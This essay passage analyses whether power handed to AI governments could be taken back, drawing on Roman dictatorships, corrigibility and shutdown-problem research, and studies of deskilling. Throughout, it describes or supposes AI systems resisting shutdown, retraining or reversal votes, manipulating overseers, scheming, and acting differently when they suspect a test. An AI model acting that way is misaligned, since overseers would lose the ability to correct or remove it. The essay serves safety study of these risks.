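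When people ask an AI system to give back power, any promise they make in return is hard to believe. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), reformers may sincerely offer to compensate rulers who leave peacefully, but nobody has an incentive to pay them once they have gone. An AI system that gave up its credentials would likewise be trusting people who could then delete the system.

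A constitution that gives the former rulers a veto may not reassure them either. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that such vetoes are not enough by themselves, and that the old elite keeps actual control in so-called transitions from above. Before Myanmar's army allowed competitive elections, it reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for itself, enough to block constitutional amendments. It also kept its weapons, and in February 2021, after its opponents won a second landslide, it seized the government again.

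An AI system that made this kind of bargain would give back the offices but keep the means to retake them, so the trust-handoff would continue.

William III's bargain with Parliament was more stable because each side kept needing the other. The Crown had to propose any spending, and Parliament had to approve it. An AI system might accept a smaller role if people still needed its work and it still needed their electricity. If it controlled its own power supply, it would have less reason to keep to that role.

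These measures can reinforce one another. If continuing benefits raised the value of returning power to 80, the required probability would fall to 10 percent. Three of the officials in the earlier calculation would then be enough, because the chance that at least one of them refuses is about 14 percent.

### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic repeatedly gave one man extraordinary power and got it back. In an emergency, one of the two consuls who headed the state each year named a dictator to do a particular job, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator had to finish within six months. Cincinnatus, the most famous, supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks.

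Roman historians wrote down such stories centuries later and probably embellished them. But Roman records list dozens of dictators up to 202 BC, and none is known to have kept the office by force. One did try to exceed his task. According to the historian Livy, the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius in 363 BC to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, but he began raising an army instead. The tribunes, who represented the common people, made him resign.

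Nobody served as dictator for the next 120 years. Then Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit and a mandate to reorganise the state. He had many of his enemies killed, rewrote the constitution, and stepped down within about three years. Julius Caesar became dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, later for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life.

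The missing deadline can't be the whole explanation. Sulla's supporters passed the law that gave him unlimited time while his army controlled Rome, and Caesar's fixed terms didn't stop him from getting longer ones.

The army had changed first. Early dictators commanded farmers who served for a campaign and wanted to go home. These men had little to gain from keeping a dictator in office, and the consuls, tribunes and Senate could still lead resistance to him. By Sulla's time, many soldiers were poor men who served for years and relied on their general for land when they left. When Sulla first marched on Rome in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, according to the historian Appian, but the ordinary soldiers followed him and he took the city.

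Returning power had also become more dangerous. An early dictator could expect honour from his fellow senators and perhaps another term as consul. Caesar's enemies wanted to prosecute him once he gave up his command, and by 49 BC neither side had much reason to believe the other's promises.

Sulla's resignation is harder to explain, because nobody could have forced him to resign. He may have thought his work was finished, and the veterans he had settled across Italy made retirement fairly safe, so he may have preferred giving up power to keeping it. But the Romans got back a constitution he had redesigned, and other generals had seen that an army would march on Rome.

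A group of senators killed Caesar for keeping power, within two months of his becoming dictator for life. This didn't restore the Republic, because his soldiers became loyal to his heirs. Even Caesar had needed soldiers to follow him, but an AI system that directed its own weapons would not.

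## Whether AI systems would accept reversal

The Roman dictator Sulla resigned even though nobody could have forced him to. Once people can no longer punish an AI system for keeping power, it too will return power only if it values doing so at least as much as keeping it. But developers can train an AI system before it is given power and try to make it willing to step down, which the Romans could not do with their generals.

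### What corrigibility asks of an AI system

Researchers call this willingness corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that a corrigible system does at a minimum:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
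- It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An AI administration that met this standard would give the auditors honest figures before a vote and hand over its credentials if it lost. It would also report any fault in the controls keyholders use to restrict it, and would not train a successor that ignored the court.

Almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to resist reversal. Suppose a system's only goal is to keep a pension fund solvent. It can't protect the fund after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. It also has a reason to stop officials from retraining it to care more about today's pensioners, because a system with that goal would probably spend the fund faster. Soares and colleagues point out that explaining what the programmers really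 meant doesn't solve this. The system may understand them perfectly and still judge the change by its current goal.

Designers could penalise the system for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues doubt this would work, because the system would still gain by influencing people and would look for ways to do so that the designers' definition of deception didn't cover.

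It is also hard to set the right reward for stepping down. Suppose an AI administration expects to achieve 100 units of whatever it values by staying in office, and its designers promise it a fixed reward for leaving when ordered. A reward of 60 gives the system a reason to prevent the order, while a reward of 140 gives it a reason to provoke the order, perhaps by governing badly until voters lose patience. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes whenever the system revises its forecasts.

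Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Under conditions that look innocuous, a system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. A system with enough preferences between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these two. The more patient the system is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later. People would want an AI administration to be patient enough to build power stations that pay off in 20 years, but the same patience would make it willing to spend money this year to still be in office then.

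In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says he thinks such arguments prove less than they seem to. He compares an AI system to a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A system that would prefer to keep running may also stop when people ask, either because it cares about their wishes or because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Anyone who expects the system to continue towards a catastrophe after an urgent warning has to assume that it cares very little about people, and Thorstad says this assumption needs its own defence.

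This is a good reply when people are warning the system that it is about to kill them. But a vote to end AI government may mean only that people would rather govern themselves, and a system that cares about them a great deal could think they are making a mistake.

### The off-switch game

A system has more reason to listen to people when it isn't sure what is good for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure exactly how good its plan would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

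Suppose the AI's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*. She then allows a good action only 1 − *e* of the time and lets a bad one through *e* of the time, so deferring is worth

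6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is more than 0 when *e* is below about 43 percent, so an uncertain robot should accept correction even from someone who judges only a little better than a coin toss.

The robot has much less reason to defer if it is confident. The payoffs in the table stay the same, and only the probability the robot assigns to the action being good changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
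|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% of the time |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, even one who never errs, and it loses if the person does err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch.

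An AI system that really was wiser than its overseers would belong near the bottom of the table. After 30 years of AI government, it might view the citizens much as the car views the toddler. A mistaken but very confident system would belong in the same rows, and it is the one people would most need to stop.

The table also assumes that people are equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. If the best policies look alien, as Adelstein expects, people will block good ones more often, and deferring will be worth even less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

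A vote for reversal should still make an AI government less confident that it is governing well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people reverse 60 percent of bad handoffs and 5 percent of good ones. A system that was 90 percent sure it was governing well should be only 43 percent sure after losing the vote. With the payoffs from that example, staying in office is then worth about −243, far less than human control, so the system should hand back control.

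But if the system began 99 percent sure, it would still be 89 percent sure after losing. Staying would be worth about 35, so it would have a reason to ignore the voters for their own good. An AI system could want only what is best for people, reason correctly from the vote, and still refuse to leave. People therefore need the system to be disposed to step down even when it calculates that staying is better.

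### Systems that don't weigh the matter up

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI systems not to care when people shut them down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the life of the system. A POST system that manages money would prefer a ten-year life with higher earnings to a ten-year life with lower earnings. But it would have no preference between any ten-year life and any eleven-year life, however much it earned in either, and would choose between them at random. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, the system would act as if it couldn't affect the date of its shutdown, so it wouldn't give up anything to change that date.

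To train this disposition, developers give a system less reward if it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The method has worked in simple game-playing agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies it to language models.

A reversal may not involve a shutdown, though. An AI system that loses control of the budget and becomes an adviser runs for as long as before, so a POST system could still prefer to keep that control, and fight for it. Thornley notes that designers could use similar conditions wherever they want a system to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. Designers might therefore train an AI administration to have no preference between terms of office of different lengths.

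They would also have to define the end of a term carefully. In Thornley's proposal, "shutdown" can be defined as receiving a particular signal, and the system may still protect itself against accidents. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot should wait for a gap in the traffic. By the same logic, an AI government might accept the official signal but guard its data centres against anyone who tried to cut the power by hand. The definition would therefore have to count the manual switch that people kept as a last resort as a signal too.

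A system that doesn't mind being removed from its role also has less reason to behave well in it. Thornley describes an agent that can either earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1 percent chance of being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance. If it survives, it will make another $100. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average, and theft only $3. But the agent ignores how its choice affects the chance of shutdown, and theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it survives, so it steals. Voters usually hope that a government will behave because it wants to stay in power. This agent lacks that incentive, so people would have to shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, as Thornley proposes.

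Thorstad adds that indifference makes such systems perform worse, because they choose at random between running for a short time and running for a long time, even when running longer would let them do far more good.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system five separate goals in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off future options and, last, do its task well. Designers weight the goals so differently that no success at the task can make up for a failure to wait. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that such a system always defers, however sure it is that the human is wrong. If the system has learned the goals only approximately, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

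If an AI system had to wait for approval before every action, there would be no handoff. People who wanted one would have to reserve the top priority for orders about who governs, and leave the system free to make ordinary decisions. They would also still have to govern well afterwards, because a perfectly corrigible system can do harm on balance, as Nayebi shows. No general test can determine whether a system that attackers have altered will ever stop being corrigible. Auditors can check behaviour over a limited period, which is another reason to prefer grants of authority that expire, but five years of government may be far longer than any period they could check.

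### Which order is lawful?

If orders about who governs come first, the system has to recognise a valid one. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would have it use the law to do this. They argue that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes work, such as government, to obey a broad range of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, so they would refuse an illegal order that an "AI henchman" would carry out. Developers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about them, and an agent could consult a lawyer in a hard case.

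Building respect for the law into AI systems is especially useful when punishment can't work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than they are, and that threats may not deter agents whose motives differ from human ones. An agent that accepted the law as a standard for its own conduct would comply anyway. The law also offers ways to settle disputes about its meaning, as Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out, whereas people have no agreed court for moral disputes.

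But people may be arguing about those ways of settling arguments. Suppose a court rules that voters have ended an AI system's authority by 50.4 percent to 49.6. The legislature replies that blank ballots should have counted, dismisses the judges and appoints new ones, who rule the other way. A law-following system has to obey one court or the other, so it must decide whether the legislature had the right to dismiss the judges. Even if it acted in good faith, it would be ruling on its own removal and could decide who governs. A rule that it must always obey the highest court wouldn't help when two sets of judges claim to be that court. The rule would also give a faction a strong reason to take control of the judges first.

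The system might also receive forged orders. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that when AI agents had no way to check who had sent a shutdown order, the ones that reliably obeyed real orders were often easy to stop with fake ones. One model stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders that the researchers had planted in its files. Another stopped for none of them, but it also ignored many real orders. Giving agents a way to check a digital signature made most of them obey real orders much more often.

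A signature would work well for confirming that three of the five people who hold an AI government's credentials had sent the order. It would not show that the vote behind the order was fair or that nobody had threatened them.

Drafters can at least limit the harm from a wrong guess. They could require the system to do only caretaker work, such as paying pensions, whenever it doubts a signed order, until a court named in advance rules on the order. A false order would then interrupt good government for a few weeks but wouldn't give the plotters any power. A genuine one would take partial effect at once, even if the system thought it was unlawful. If rival courts both claimed the right to decide, people would have to settle that between themselves while the system continued its caretaker work.

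### Giving power back unasked

AI systems might start a reversal themselves. They might decide that people had handed off control too early, because too few had agreed to it or because the outside dangers were smaller than they had seemed. They might finish a limited job, such as defeating a hostile AI, and stop there because nobody had chosen them for the next phase. Or they might need to become more capable to make further progress, but find that they couldn't make more capable versions of themselves trustworthy.

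All of these reasons let the AI systems decide when to hand back control. American presidents were also supposed to give up emergency powers when the emergency ended, but they repeatedly judged that it hadn't. A cautious AI system could sincerely believe for decades that the danger hadn't quite passed. Systems are more likely to hand back control for these reasons if people define the job narrowly at the start and say what would count as finishing it.

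Misaligned systems might hand power back too. A system could know that its values were wrong and still be honest enough to say so and step down. It might also see bad values spreading among other AI systems and resign before it adopted them.

An AI system with flawed values might still report the flaw. Training may shape some dispositions well and others badly, so a system could end up with a distorted idea of the public interest but a sound habit of reporting its own faults. Human judges sometimes withdraw from a case because they know they are biased. But the system would have to notice the fault while using the values that contained it. It would also have to care about the fault, which a schemer by definition would not. Soares and colleagues argue that a system can know exactly what its makers intended and still prefer the goal it has.

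For a rough estimate, suppose again that schemers account for four in five bad handoffs and never give power back. If the remaining systems notice their fault half the time, and then step down in four cases out of five, voluntary handbacks would end 8 percent of bad handoffs. With the earlier payoffs, that is worth having as long as fewer than about 4 percent of good AI governments resign because they wrongly doubt themselves. But 8 percent is too few for voluntary handbacks to replace a procedure that people can start themselves.

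### Whether successors would inherit the disposition

By the time people ask an AI system to step down, AI systems might have designed their own replacements several times, so the system in charge may not be the one people appointed. This is why the definition of corrigibility also covers new systems.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research hopes that corrigibility will improve with each generation of AI systems. On this view, if the first systems are good enough, they will want to make their successors more corrigible, and will make reasonable judgments when it is unclear what that requires. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge.

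The ability to recover lost corrigibility makes a large difference over many generations. Suppose each new generation has a 2 percent chance of losing its corrigibility. If nothing repairs the loss, the chance that the twentieth generation is still corrigible is 67 percent. If a generation that isn't corrigible has a 50 percent chance of producing a corrigible successor, the chance that a generation isn't corrigible levels off at about 4 percent.

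Those repairs have to come from the faulty generation, or from people who notice the fault in time. A system that has become slightly careless about human oversight might still want its successor to do better, but a scheming system would pass on its own aims if it could. If it did, the systems would no longer correct the fault themselves.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get into. One danger is that safety work will take too much effort. Keeping successors aligned might take ten times as much research as making them capable, or almost none. If rivals are close behind, the AI systems might have to build a more capable successor before they could be confident in it, to stay ahead. They might not know they were falling short, since neither they nor people can easily measure progress on safety work.

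Letting AI systems clarify what corrigibility means could also allow them to weaken it over successive generations. One generation might decide that it need not obey orders from officials who have been misled. The next might decide that officials who disagree with its advice must have been misled. Each step could look sensible, and the last system would sincerely call itself corrigible. People could reduce this risk by keeping the definition in a law that the systems may not amend, and by testing each generation against the original wording.

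### What developers ask of their models

No country has a legal procedure for reversal that developers could train their models to obey, but some developers have published rules on related matters.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives high priority to "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee the dispositions and actions of AI". Claude may argue with a decision or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes prevent Claude from doing something good. This is the right way to handle the confident system in the off-switch game, because the restriction doesn't depend on the system thinking that people know better.

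The company also expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it treats granting "irrevocable forms of high-stakes power" as a much bigger step that calls for "extreme caution". When Claude judges whether someone's power is legitimate, it should consider whether they got it by a fair process, whether they use it openly, and whether others can still check or undo it. If Claude has strong evidence that its normal chain of oversight has broken down, for example because someone has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. This resembles the caretaker rule, except that a caretaker has to keep essential services such as electricity running.

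OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, bars models from pursuing self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. It also requires a model working on its own to have an agreed scope, including a time at which it must stop unless the user confirms that it should continue, so its authority over that task lapses by default.

These rules mainly concern correction by a developer, or by the businesses and people who use its models. A government that handed power to one of these models would also need it to obey a court or an electorate, even if the developer objected.

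### Does the training work?

Developers can influence these dispositions, but the results don't always carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the models' test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits.

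Training a model on mock reversal votes might therefore achieve little. Teaching it why people want to be able to take power back would probably work better, but even that might not carry over to a real reversal.

Biyani and colleagues found that current models usually accept shutdown, but none of the seven they tested did so every time. Thorstad cautions against drawing large conclusions from such experiments, because nothing important depended on whether the models stopped. This caution also applies to the cases where models complied, because stopping a coding task when told to does not show that a model would give up control of a government.

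Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that they had trained the model o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. The share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also noticed more often that it was being tested, which the researchers found made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not suspect a test.

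Newer models also often say they suspect they are being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 95 percent of test runs and always behaves well when it does, but resists correction in 20 percent of the other runs. Testers would see it resist in only 1 percent of all runs. In real use, where it rarely suspected a test, it would resist nearly 20 percent of the time. A model that suspects a test may behave no differently as a result, but testers can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

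Researchers can make their tests harder to spot. When Biyani and colleagues built tests from real conversations between developers and AI agents, outside judges found them significantly harder to recognise than tests built from standard benchmarks. Researchers would find it much harder to disguise a test in which an AI system is told that it runs a country and has just lost a vote. A government could get somewhat better evidence from its yearly rehearsals, because an order to give up one region for a week would be real. A system waiting for a better opportunity to resist would obey that order, but the rehearsal could still expose one that was overconfident, careless or badly trained.

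## Whether people could still govern after a reversal

Even if an AI system accepted a vote to end its control and handed over every credential, the reversal could fail because nobody knew how to do the work. The earlier worked example valued a return to human control at 0, which assumes that people would govern about as well as they did before the handoff. Suppose instead that they have forgotten how, so human government is now worth −400. Ending a bad handoff then gains 100 instead of 500, and ending a good one by mistake loses 500 instead of 100. The handoff is worth 23.5 if it can be reversed and 40 if it can't. With the other figures unchanged, the option to reverse is worth keeping only if the human government that follows is worth more than about −243.

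Keeping human decision-making institutions in place, as *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* advises, is probably not enough. One reader of the essay replied that institutions can continue to exist formally while the people in them, who now only review an AI system's proposals, lose the competence to take over. The reader added that people tend to delegate the hardest decisions first, and those are the ones that taught officials judgment. The loss is also hard to notice, because someone can write convincing reviews long after losing the ability to do the work. It is even harder to notice when the handoff succeeds, because nothing goes wrong to expose it.

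People could lose skill, institutions, information or the will to reverse a handoff, and a remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for the others. A tax ministry, for example, might have experienced staff but no power to make companies answer its letters. It might have staff and powers but no figures except those the AI system supplied. Or it might have all three in a country where hardly anyone wanted to take tax decisions back.

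### What happens to skill when AI does the work

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out these growths. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

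The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced growths per procedure hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

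A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of procedures before they had AI, 31.5 percent while they used it and 30.0 percent after they stopped. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures after they stopped, so the trial could have missed a small decline.

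Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains the difference, officials might recover lost skills after a reversal, because they would work without the AI system every day. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

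We can't infer much from either trial about a country that hasn't governed itself for 30 years, because the doctors in both kept doing colonoscopies. Finding a growth on a screen is also a narrower skill than deciding how to divide a budget.

Research on pilots comes closer, because it separates different kinds of skill. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Inside Science, testers varied the level of automation, introduced system failures and graded the pilots. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. But how well they did the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. A companion study in the same simulator sessions, described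 by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered when nothing was happening.

Governing relies almost entirely on the second kind of skill. An official who watched an AI system run the budget for ten years might resemble a pilot whose mind had wandered, but would have no equivalent of the hand-eye skills that pilots kept. Sixteen pilots is a small sample, though, and all of them had learned to fly by hand before relying on automation.

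People can also do worse on their own immediately after using an AI chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on fraction problems, and some could ask an AI assistant that had the answers. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

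Some of that gap may exist because the researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed more weak participants from the group without AI. A second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71 percent of problems and the group without AI solving 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

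These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and participants had nothing at stake, so the results can't show how decades of reliance would affect a civil service. Other research is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI access learned an unfamiliar software library less well than those without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, finds that AI's effects on what people can later do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The effect seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though no study has firmly established this.

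A country could lose its skills even if no individual forgot anything. Suppose 5 percent of its experienced officials leave each year and nobody trains replacements, because the AI system does their work. After ten years, 60 percent of the original officials would remain, and after 30 years, 21 percent would, most of them close to retirement. This loss would occur even if the disputed colonoscopy results were wrong. In a long handoff, it is also more serious than individuals losing their skills, because a doctor who has become careless may recover with a few months of practice, but people who have never run a treasury need someone to teach them.

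### Bringing services back

Governments have taken back work they once contracted out. In 1985 Paris gave private companies 25-year contracts to distribute its water. The city council voted in November 2008 to bring the service back, and a public company, Eau de Paris, took over on January 1, 2010. The city saved about €35 million in the first year and cut the price of water by 8 percent in 2011.

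Paris had several advantages. It timed the change for when the contracts ran out, so it didn't have to pay to end them early. It had kept majority control of the company that produced the water, and with it a good deal of expertise. Workers from the private companies moved to the new public one. The city still had to take over customer records and billing, which the companies had run for decades.

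Berlin's return was slower and more expensive. The city sold 49.9 percent of its water company in 1999, under contracts it kept secret. In a 2011 referendum, voters demanded that the city publish them. The city bought back the shares in 2012 and 2013 for about €1.2 billion.

The Transnational Institute, a research group that favours public ownership, counted more than 1,400 cases worldwide between 2000 and 2019 in which public bodies took over services, including some that had never been private. The count includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many other cities tried and failed, or decided that a return would be too expensive. But it does show that governments can sometimes take back a complex service after contracting it out.

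These cases are weaker evidence about AI, because the people who did the work usually stayed. In Paris, someone who repaired pipes in December could repair the same pipes in January for a different employer. After a long handoff to AI, the knowledge would be in the system that people were removing, and there might be no workforce to transfer. Paris needed more than a year even with experienced staff, so a country without them would probably need several years.

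A country could shorten that time by keeping the AI system as a teacher, if it trusted the system enough. It could also hire officials from a country that still governed itself, but not if every country had handed off the same work at about the same time. That is a reason for some countries to wait, though competition may make waiting difficult.

### When institutions stop needing people

Trained officials aren't enough if the institutions they return to no longer respond to the public. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses the gradual disempowerment hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

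The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems replace workers, companies can earn money without employees, and governments can collect most of their revenue from those companies instead of from wages. As AI systems take over more administration, officials also have less reason to worry about losing public cooperation. AI-made books, videos and conversation could persuade people that these changes are normal or even good. Each change makes the others easier, and any company or country that holds back falls behind its competitors.

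*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people inside a government might lose the ability to govern. An institution that treats human judgment as slow and expensive has a reason to leave it out. Each time it does, people become less able to judge the next decision. Eventually they still have votes and formal authority, but no real power.

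A legal reversal wouldn't necessarily restore people's influence over their government. Voters might elect a human legislature, but if the government got 90 percent of its revenue from a few automated companies, legislators would have good reason to listen to those companies first, just as rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their citizens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Whether they have such a means depends partly on where the government gets its money.

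*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a sympathetic but sceptical reply to the hypothesis. It argues that people would no longer earn wages but would still own companies and other assets, and could tax AI systems' earnings. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons not to lose control, and if the systems were aligned, truthful AI advisers could warn them. The essay therefore argues that, without misalignment, power would become concentrated among a few people rather than pass out of human control. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because the process would be slow, people could also study it as it happened and respond.

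Jedlička is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that in accounts of gradual disempowerment, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people form movements, fight over new technology and sometimes reverse a trend. British kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution rather than through unnoticed drift.

Supporters of the hypothesis doubt that good advice would be enough. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. More skilful diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw, making a settlement impossible. He isn't certain which would happen, but thinks it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

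The sceptics are probably right that some people would keep power for a long time if the AI systems were aligned, but a "return to human control" might then mean control by a few owners and officials. The claim that people can respond as problems appear also assumes that they will still have the skill to respond, institutions that answer to them, and information about what is going wrong. Laws could protect people after they had lost their bargaining power, but as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out, that protection would depend on whether whoever enforced the laws was aligned.

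### Judging the AI system by its own reports

People won't vote for a reversal if they never see a reason to. Suppose an AI administration makes 10,000 important decisions a year and gets 100 of them badly wrong. In the first year, human inspectors check 20 percent of the decisions and find about 20 of the bad ones. The system seems reliable and inspection is expensive, so the government halves the number of checks every year. By the sixth year, inspectors look at fewer than 1 percent of decisions. Even if the number of bad decisions has doubled to 200, they will find only about one, and the public record will show that errors have fallen by about 95 percent.

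This can happen without anyone lying. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that can only give advice. Such a system gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. Testers may therefore confirm at launch that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding will become outdated as the user comes to trust the system more.

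AI systems might also write the summaries that replaced inspection. If those summaries were positive whether the government was doing well or badly, people would learn nothing from them. A citizen who was 90 percent sure of the AI system before reading them should still be 90 percent sure afterwards, though after ten years of good news most people would probably feel much surer. Companies such as Anthropic already leave most monitoring of their agents to automatic review. This is sensible when people can't read everything, but human reviewers need some way to find out what it misses.

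*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself, but becomes disempowering if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. People therefore don't have to distrust everything an AI system tells them. By this test, voters who read independent accounts and chose to keep an AI government would not have been disempowered. If they had known only the system's own version, they might have made the same choice, but neither they nor anyone else could have told whether it was a good one.

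People could lose the will to take back control even if they have good information. Someone who was born under AI government and has always received a pension on time may see human government as outdated, and might be right. But even voters who dislike the AI system may prefer it to candidates who have never run anything, so a lack of skill can also weaken the will to reverse.

### Keeping people able to govern

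The simplest remedy is for officials to write their own decision before looking at the AI system's proposal. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants which withhold direct answers can prevent losses in performance, but haven't yet been shown to leave people better off than working without AI. An official who decides 40 cases a day with AI might manage ten this way, so a government could require it only for a sample of cases. Officials in a hurry may also copy the system's proposal and claim to have written their decision first.

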